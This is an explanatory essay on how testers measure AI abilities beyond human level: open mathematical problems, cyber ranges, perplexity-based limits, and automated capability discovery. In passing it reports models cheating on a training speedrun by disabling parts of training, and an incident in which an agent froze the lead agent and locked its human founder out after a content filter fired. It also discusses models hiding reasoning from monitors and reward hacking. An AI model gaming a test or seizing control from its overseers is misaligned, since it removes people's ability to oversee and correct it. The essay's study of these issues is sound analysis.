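They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose from two conjectures to five. One of the three new results disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Astra resolved the original two conjectures in every attempt, so its first score was not luck. It resolved one of the other three in two of four attempts, and each of the remaining two in one of three attempts. All these attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

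The broadest count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any one of those years was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade, so AI did more than find counterexamples.

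Ranking problems by mentions doesn't require anyone to judge which ones matter, but it measures how famous a problem is rather than how hard. The choice of ranking can make a large difference. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare the importance of two at a time. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release covered 90 of those 500.

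The 32% in djbinder's count and the 3% in *FrontierMath Erdős* measure different things. The count covers everything that people and AI systems achieved in half a year with unlimited attempts, including work in which mathematicians guided the AI. The 3% is what one model, Astra, achieved alone with one cheap attempt per problem. Bloom also chose from the problems still open in August, after AI had solved many of the easier ones. This made his list harder, much as removing questions that models could answer made Humanity's Last Exam harder.

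The count is strong evidence on whether AI can exceed all people working together, because many mathematicians had tried the best-known problems for decades. It is weaker evidence about what a particular model can do by itself.

### Tasks with no top score

Some tasks have a clear goal but no known best answer. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. The test is still useful after a model beats the human record, because the next model can write an even faster program. PostTrainBench measures how well a model can improve other models through further training. Its best score in May 2026 was 51.1%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, although scores can't exceed 100%.

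Scores on speed tests still bunch together near the best possible program, as chess ratings do near perfect play. If no program can finish a task in less than one second, results of 1.02 and 1.01 seconds will look almost equal, and the testers may not know that the limit is so close.

METR has proposed a way to measure such improvements in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the person would on a larger one. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have made 82 recorded improvements, which together cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup.

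To price the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, or around $2,500. If an AI agent's improvement for a budget b is g(b) per cent, its expenditure horizon is the budget at which

g(b) = b / 2,500

An agent that quickly finds a 1% improvement and then gets stuck has a horizon of $2,500, because a person would need that much money to achieve the same improvement.

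METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record set in March 2026. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Some models tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but that most of them only adjusted settings. METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5, so the low figures may already be out of date.

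The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work, which METR considers very uncertain. If people actually needed $5,000 for each 1% gain, the agent that got stuck would have a horizon of $5,000 without being any better. The price may also have changed during the contest. A 33-fold increase equals about 350 successive 1% gains. At $2,500 each, these would cost nearly $900,000, but METR estimates the total human effort at about $250,000. If both estimates are roughly right, the early gains were much cheaper than the later ones, so "1% faster" does not always represent the same difficulty.

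### Letting events decide

A forecast needs no answer key when the tester asks the question, because the event will supply the answer. If an event has a chance p, given the available evidence, and a forecaster says f, the error, again measured by squaring the distance from the outcome, is on average

error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is zero when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The first term is error that nobody can remove without better evidence.

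Testers need many questions to distinguish between good forecasters. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who always says 60% has 0.22. A tester would need about 336 independent questions before the expected gap between their scores was twice its standard error. If the second forecaster said 68% instead, the tester would need about 8,400.

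A superhuman forecaster could do much better than this by finding evidence that people had overlooked. It might discover that two thirds of the events had a 95% chance of happening and the rest only 20%. Its average error would then fall to 0.085, far below that of a forecaster who knew only the overall rate. Forecasting can therefore measure ability well above human level without testers having to understand how the system made its predictions.

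The main drawback of testing forecasts against real outcomes is the wait. A model will be long out of date by the time a ten-year forecast can be checked. Testers can use events that are only weeks away, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to longer forecasts. They could also ask about past events, though the model may have read about what happened. Many questions also depend on the same event, and fifty questions about one election provide much less information about a model's skill than fifty about unrelated subjects.

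Real outcomes also cannot settle every practical question. In Manheim's example, doctors wrongly reject a treatment. A randomised trial could show whether it works, but only if the doctors were willing to try it.

### A network with no planted way in

Testers can get real outcomes within hours by building a small environment where the events take place. The UK's AI Security Institute does this for cyberattacks with "cyber ranges", or simulated computer networks. In its earlier ranges, according to the institute, experts arranged weaknesses into a sequence that led from the starting point to the goal, so they knew at least one solution.

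The institute planted no such route in its hardest range, Zero Energy. Its staff spent five months building the network of a fictional research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. They gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports the institute's earlier prediction that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

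In December 2026 the institute announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

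These results show that a test can measure an ability its makers could not demonstrate themselves. The makers could recognize and confirm success without knowing how anyone would achieve it. However, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though still no login credentials. The makers hadn't planned the other openings either, but this one changed the starting point, so the result doesn't show how the models would do from the intended one. It is also harder to notice that a task is too easy when nobody knows the solution.

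The conditions favoured the models in other ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. The network was also small, with none of the cloud services most organisations use. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

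Zero Energy became saturated as soon as a model could solve it. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above about 78%, but set no upper limit on its ability. The two Astra models can still be compared by cost. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute believes both are probably more capable than the test could show.

### Does ASI-Bench go beyond its makers' knowledge?

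*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), named for artificial superintelligence, is designed to test whether AI can explore the unknown instead of reproducing what people have taught it. The benchmark consists of 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to medicine. Each project comes in four versions with the same data, goal and scoring rules but different amounts of guidance. In one project, the system must predict how a physical quantity changes over space and time. The easiest version supplies the governing equation and the steps for solving it, while in the harder versions the system must work out the equation from the data.

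| What the system receives | Average of 18 set-ups | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The full method, step by step | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Only the general method | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Only the goal and the data | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| The goal, the data and irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems still depend heavily on human guidance. Removing the step-by-step instructions causes most of the drop, and removing the name of the method as well adds very little. The systems therefore seem to have less trouble choosing a method than making it work. Part of the drop may occur because the full instructions include choices of parameters, so a system that follows them is more likely to reproduce the makers' results than one that makes different but equally reasonable choices.

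ASI-Bench is limited by what its makers know. They chose the problems from scientific sources, produced a reference solution for each one, and wrote scoring rules that they tested against it. A system that finds its own method is doing something harder than following instructions, but it is still rediscovering what people already know how to do. If a system found a better method than the makers had, the scoring rules might not reward the improvement. The benchmark measures independence from instructions, and a perfect score would be evidence that a system can do research at the level of the benchmark's makers.

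The time spent building it also supports Esposito and Zhang's concern about expensive questions. Its makers spent more than 31,000 hours on the 60 projects, or over 500 hours per project. Using an unsolved problem avoids the work of solving it first, but someone still has to choose it and build a reliable way to check answers.

### What a failure means

Unlike an exam question, an open problem has no answer key to show that it can be solved. When a model fails, the problem may be too hard for that model, too hard for any system, or impossible. Before December 2026, nobody could have told from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures whether Zero Energy could be solved at all.

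Each repeated attempt adds only a little evidence about whether a model can solve a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 further attempts, about three each, on 56 of the conjectures that Astra had not resolved, and all of them failed. But three failures on a conjecture are strong evidence only against a success rate above 63%, so Astra might still be able to solve some of these conjectures one time in four.

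Another project, First Proof, removes part of this uncertainty by using problems that mathematicians have recently solved but not published, so every problem is solvable and no model can have read the solution. In its second round, four AI systems produced 39 submissions for ten problems, and 30 expert referees reviewed them. For seven of the problems, at least one submission passed. However, using solved problems again limits their difficulty to what some person has managed, and the referees have to repeat their work for every new system.

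Very hard problems also fail to separate weaker models. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, four of the five models scored zero, though they surely differ in ability. One of them might even have had a 50% chance of solving each of the two conjectures Astra solved, since such a model would still score zero in one run out of four.

### Uneven steps and a shrinking supply

A count of solved problems is an uneven measure of ability. One problem may need a new theory, while another that looks just as hard may need only a small change to a known method. Mathematicians often can't tell which is which until they study the solution. Bloom, writing as a board member in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, warns that tastes differ so much that every mathematician will wonder why some problems are on the list. Problems can also be solved together. Seven of the 68 Erdős conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets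 of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new insight could conceivably settle all seven.

Item response theory can't easily even out the steps, because it requires results from many models on the same questions, and open problems rarely provide them. A problem stops being open once someone solves it, and later models may have learned the published solution. Testers can still give later models the problems that remain unsolved, but these become fewer and probably harder.

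If AI kept resolving djbinder's 100 problems at the same proportional rate, the 68 left in December 2026 would fall to about 21 within 18 months. The hardest ones may last much longer, but people may also stop supplying new ones. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) warns that publishing a list of open problems now turns a field into a target. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reports that some researchers no longer end their papers with conjectures because they fear that bots will collect them. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that mathematicians have usually found new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so rapid solutions may slow the discovery of new ones.

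Programs can generate many new conjectures, but it is uncertain how many of these matter. Optimisation tasks should remain useful for longer, since people will always want faster programs and cheaper designs. But someone has to be able to measure the result of every such task, which excludes a great deal even in mathematics. Of the 57,410 open problems listed on Left to Solve, only 1,939 had a formal statement in Lean. Fields such as history, law and ethics have few questions that a program or an event could settle.

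Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that a model has proposed, but mathematicians would still have to judge whether it was worth proving.

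## Can prediction error measure ability beyond human level?

Any document can serve as a test without anyone having to write questions. A tester shows a model the first few words, asks what comes next, and checks the model's answer against the document.

Developers already train language models this way. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers measure how well the model predicts text they held back from training. The usual measure is perplexity. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies use perplexity to agree on limits to how capable their models may become.

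### Perplexity in four tokens

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ, given the tokens before it)

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text "She put the kettle" continues with "on and waited patiently", and each word is one token:

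| Next token | Model's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| on | 80% | 0.22 |
| and | 50% | 0.69 |
| waited | 25% | 1.39 |
| patiently | 10% | 2.30 |

The last column averages 1.15, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens at each step. If it had given "patiently" a probability of 20%, its perplexity would have been 2.7. At 0.1%, it would have been 10, because the measure heavily penalises a model that gives the actual word a very low probability.

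Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss", or just "loss". A lower loss means better predictions.

### No human ceiling, but a floor

Measuring loss requires no question writer, answer key or judge, and good predictions can require abilities that no person has. For example, a web page might give the product of two huge primes and then list the factors. A model that could factor the product would predict the factors' digits almost perfectly, while every other model would have to guess.

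But such passages are rare, and perplexity is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million depends on some remarkable ability, and a model that gains this ability raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1% to nearly 100%. Its loss falls by only 0.000007. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could easily lower the loss more. Perplexity can therefore keep improving far beyond human level without our being able to tell from it which abilities have improved.

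There is also a limit to how low loss can go, because text is partly unpredictable. If half of all writers would continue a sentence with "patiently" and half with "quietly", the best possible forecast gives each word 50%, and the average loss on that word is ln 2, or 0.69. In general,

average loss = entropy of the text + extra loss from wrong probabilities

No model can reduce its average prediction error below the entropy of the text. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess English passages letter by letter, and from the results he estimated the entropy of English at between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss. Nobody knows the exact entropy of the texts that AI companies use today.

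### People are worse at this than old models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a 2020 model, was right 49%. Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can state a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens. In a second experiment, participants judged how likely the real next token was compared with one suggested by a small model, and the researchers estimated perplexity from these judgements. By this estimate, people did worse than even Ada, a small version of GPT-3.

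Guessing tokens is an odd task for a person, and these participants may not have been the best possible predictors. The same GPT-3 scored only 43.9% on MMLU, so a model can be better than ordinary participants at predicting text while remaining far below experts at most other things. Models passed human level on this scale years ago, and nothing special happened when they did. Human performance is therefore a poor reference point for perplexity, and a loss of 0.7 can't be read as "twice as able as a person".

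### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence, and later techniques such as reinforcement learning bring it out. Benchmarks made for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely saturated by GPT-4, but perplexity was still useful.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's breakthroughs on open mathematical problems began with a model at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

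Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write down before answering. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

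On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included this idea in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They say there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also say developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations.

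Perplexity can't satisfy the "relative to people" part of the first principle. To choose a limit, someone would have to find out what models can do at each level of loss, which requires the other tests that perplexity is supposed to outlast.

A limit could start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 in November. A successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the older one.

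Such distances are hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and the unreleased model's loss is 0.029 lower. If the floor is 0.60, this improvement removed 18% of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.70, the improvement removed nearly half of the avoidable loss, and no model can reach 0.68.

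### One scale for several companies

Models that divide text into tokens differently can't be compared by their ordinary perplexity. Suppose another model splits "patiently" into two tokens but gives the four words the same total probability as in the example above. Its average is over five tokens instead of four, so its perplexity is 2.5 instead of 3.2, although its prediction is no better.

Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes this problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested doing so. The companies would also need a common test text. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft has already shown this can work by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, divided into tokens the same way. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

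The choice of text still matters. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. OpenAI says that its sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

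### Does ability follow loss?

Before reasoning models became common, there was strong evidence that prediction error tracks ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as prediction error fell. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas tested, which were knowledge, programming and mathematics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that models of different sizes trained on the same data performed about equally well when their prediction error was equal. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, which fits Pachocki's account of abilities appearing suddenly.

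Both studies concern what models can do after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss does not register the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and on 4 December he answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, sets them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

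| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss separately, so Claude's lower loss doesn't mean it predicts better than GPT. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

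This weakness, which Pachocki had conceded, is large. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During much of that time, abilities improved faster than before. Epoch AI reports that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

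Anthropic's recent models fit Pachocki's view better. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability score of seven models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher capability score. The exception is an unreleased August model, which had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. So loss can rank models from one company quite well when the company trains them in similar ways. But Anthropic was presumably improving everything else during those months too, so the agreement doesn't prove that lower loss caused the gains. Mowshowitz raises the same doubt about OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics.

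The relationship between loss and ability seems to have changed during 2026. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster than before, but METR found no similar acceleration in the Epoch index. METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model that predicts each token much better than an older one might still gain less from a long chain of reasoning. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports. Another possible explanation is that the index's points don't all represent equal improvements.

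### Making a model look worse

Companies usually have an incentive to get the best score they can, but under a limit on loss, a company that wanted to continue would benefit from a worse score. Kaplan argues that a developer could easily raise the loss without weakening the finished product. It could change how the learning rate, which sets how much a model adjusts at each step, falls at the end of pretraining. It could also add another training goal, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training data. This need not involve deliberate cheating, because developers who no longer gain from a low loss may stop working to reduce it.

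Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse figure does a company almost no harm. Kaplan argues that a poor score on a capability index means the company has either made its product worse or lied about it, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. This is convincing for released models, because outsiders can test them, but less so for a model that a company uses only internally, since no customer would notice if the company tested it badly. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, which would help with either measure.

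### Would a limit make training riskier?

Kaplan also objects that developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller model much more on tasks with rewards, or even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage of training. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want.

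As evidence, Kaplan gives results from automated checks for misaligned behaviour in four models that went through the later stage of training together. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. There were only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its good score. A proper test would compare two equally able models, one with strong pretraining and little reinforcement learning, and the other with weaker pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning.

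OpenAI is worried that as loss falls, models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He expects that monitoring models can improve too, and still considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger. Neither company has published an experiment that directly compares the two risks.

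Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Capability indexes would catch a case like o3, which loss alone would miss, but an index saturates when its benchmarks do.

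## How can testers find abilities they did not think to look for?

Neither loss nor a capability index can identify an ability that no test covers. To find one, someone has to search for it.

Using harder questions doesn't close this coverage gap. In Burden's formula for a score, a task that nobody thought of has a weight of zero, and replacing easy programming items with hard ones only moves weight between programming tasks.

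Lee adds that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing. A test that states the task can't measure how well a model would figure that out, however long the task is.

Testers also can't narrow the search by listing what AI can't do. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that until about 2015 it was easy to name things that most people could do and AI couldn't, such as identifying an object in a picture. Many later claims like this quickly proved false. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, draws the same lesson from recent advances in breaking encryption, and expects AI to gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".

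### Abilities that came to light late

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that an existing version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems when asked for the answers directly. The same model solved 78.7% when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step".

In September 2023 the programmer Grant Slatter found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model OpenAI had just released, played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player. He had earlier concluded that GPT models could not play chess. This time he gave the model the record of a game in standard notation and let it continue the text. The versions that OpenAI had trained for conversation did much worse. OpenAI researchers later wrote that the training data for GPT-4 included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the company may have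 been less surprised than its users.

People had already tested arithmetic and chess, so neither was strictly a coverage gap. The tests gave low results because the elicitation was poor. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do. Testers therefore have to search through elicitation methods as well as tasks.

Users still find abilities by trying different prompts. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz quotes a November 2026 experiment by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wanted models to write detective fiction. Piper gave them the lead-up to a scene in an obscure novel, which they could not reproduce from memory, and asked them to predict what came next. Piper thought they wrote better when predicting than when told to write. This is one reader's taste, but others can easily repeat the experiment.

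The same newsletter reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can identify who wrote a text, which could expose people who write anonymously. When the model puts its confidence at 25% or more, it is right 87% of the time, so anyone who relied on its stated confidence would greatly underrate it. Exams and programming tests would miss this ability because they contain no similar tasks. Anthropic may have tested for it privately, though, so the case doesn't show that everyone had missed it.

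### What people find by trying things

The simplest way to search is to let people experiment with the model. Companies often hire specialists to do this before a release, and call it red teaming when the aim is to find weaknesses. An expert who gets an odd answer can follow it up at once, which a fixed test can't do. But experts tend to try things their field has taught them to consider, and they can try only a limited number.

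Suppose an unknown ability shows up in one of every 100,000 prompts that people might think of. The chance that a team will see it at least once in n prompts is

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

Suppose a model shows an ability in one of every 100,000 prompts. A team that tries 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then sends the model 100 million prompts, the ability will show up about 1,000 times. This helps explain why users discover things that testers missed. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives two examples of weaknesses that people found by trial and error. Models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" and were wrong about which of two decimals was larger.

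Users notice a simple failure more easily than an unusual success. Someone who gets a good answer may not know it is remarkable, or may not tell anyone. Companies can look for unusual successes by studying how people use their models, but they have to decide how to sort what they find. OpenAI's study of its own coding agents, for instance, gives success rates by type of work, and the agents succeeded 35% of the time at launching training runs. The study can reveal unexpected strengths and weaknesses in work that researchers already give to agents, but not abilities that nobody has tried to use.

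Other figures in the study depend less on a list of tasks. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep the leading agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. That answer reflects every use the researchers have found, including any that no benchmark covers, but it doesn't identify those uses. Interviews with the heaviest users might identify them, since those users have had the most opportunity to find such uses.

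Incident reports can also reveal behaviour that nobody had designed a test for. *AI #196* quotes a case in which the founders of a company developing a security product were using a group of AI agents. One founder asked about reproducing an old software vulnerability, which triggered a content filter and stopped the lead agent. An agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the founder out of the main interface. Testers could now turn this incident into a test in which a lead agent stops working and a second agent has to decide what to do. But incidents and public use provide evidence only once people are already using the model, which may be too late if the ability is dangerous.

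### Tests written by models

Models can write test questions much faster than people can. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used language models to generate 154 sets of questions, most of them about behaviour rather than skill. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the answers the models assigned. Using these questions, the researchers found, among other things, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

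In that study, the researchers chose the behaviours and the models wrote questions about them. Automated red teaming, in which programs search for new ways to attack a model, has a similar limit. According to Lu and colleagues, it makes safety checks more thorough but doesn't invent tasks that might reveal a completely unknown ability. Other systems invent new tasks, but only within one area, such as programming puzzles or debates.

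### Automated capability discovery

Lu and colleagues tried to automate the choice of task as well. In their method, one model acts as the "scientist" and another as the "subject", though the same model can play both parts. The scientist proposes a task family, which is a short program containing instructions, several examples and a way to score the answers. For a trivial family, the instruction might be to repeat a greeting exactly, and the program would check whether the answer matches the greeting. If a task has no single correct answer, GPT-4o grades the response.

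The search starts from an archive of such trivial tasks and repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive and proposes a new task family.
2. It checks its own program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject solves the task.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records an ability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently, and adds the task to the archive.

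After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, such as puzzles, program debugging, creative writing and interpreting legal texts. Each task cost about 10 cents. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that Lu and colleagues could not find online. It also failed some very easy tasks. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise each word and change "dog" to "cat", it did the first two but did not change "dog".

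Some of the failures were discoveries that the scientist, GPT-4o, could not have taken from its training data. That data ended in October 2023, and GPT-4o was testing a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, that came out in July 2024. On one logic puzzle, Llama repeated the same few deductions until it ran out of space.

### How good were the tasks?

Lu and colleagues asked people recruited online to check the tasks from the GPT-4o run. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and their judgements agreed with the automatic scores at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines two kinds of error:

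F1 = 2 · (correct approvals) / (2 · (correct approvals) + wrong approvals + wrong rejections)

For example, F1 would be about 0.86 if the automatic judge approved 90 of the 100 answers that people accepted, and also approved 20 that people rejected. The real judge also approved slightly too many answers. Agreement was lower on the tasks that people found very difficult, but the participants may have made more mistakes on them, so the lower agreement doesn't show whether the people or the judge was less reliable. An ability beyond human level would probably appear on those tasks.

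Wrong approvals matter more in a search for surprises than in an ordinary benchmark. If a model can't do 400 of 1,000 tasks and the judge wrongly approves its work on 5% of those, testers will credit it with 20 abilities it doesn't have. Testers who keep only the most surprising successes will keep many of these errors, much as Humanity's Last Exam collected wrong answer keys by keeping the questions that models failed. Repeating each task helps if the judge's mistakes are random, but not if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

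One of the published successes, which Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, may be a mistake of this kind. The task describes an object from three sides and asks what it is. The side view is a rectangle with a triangle on top, so the object should be a block with a pointed roof. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid with four triangular faces and didn't mention the block's upright sides. It said the pyramid was 3 units tall and the whole object 5, without explaining what made up the other 2. The task is also flawed, because the front view, read literally, is 7 units tall and the side view only 5.

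They recommend using automated discovery to supplement existing tests. The system can compile its own report of notable results, but they still found it useful for a person to pick out the most surprising ones.

### METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations

A valid task may still not be worth using. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

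The same article quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These two reports conflict only if the bar was usefulness. A design could meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth the time needed to build and run it. If so, models have improved at designing evaluations, but METR's researchers still have to think of tests themselves.

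The researchers' scores are also judgements made before the tests are run. An experienced evaluator might think a test for an unexpected ability is pointless, and score it low because of the same blind spot the test was meant to address. METR could check this by running a random sample of the rejected designs. Most of them would probably still fail, since a design can be too easy or impossible to score.

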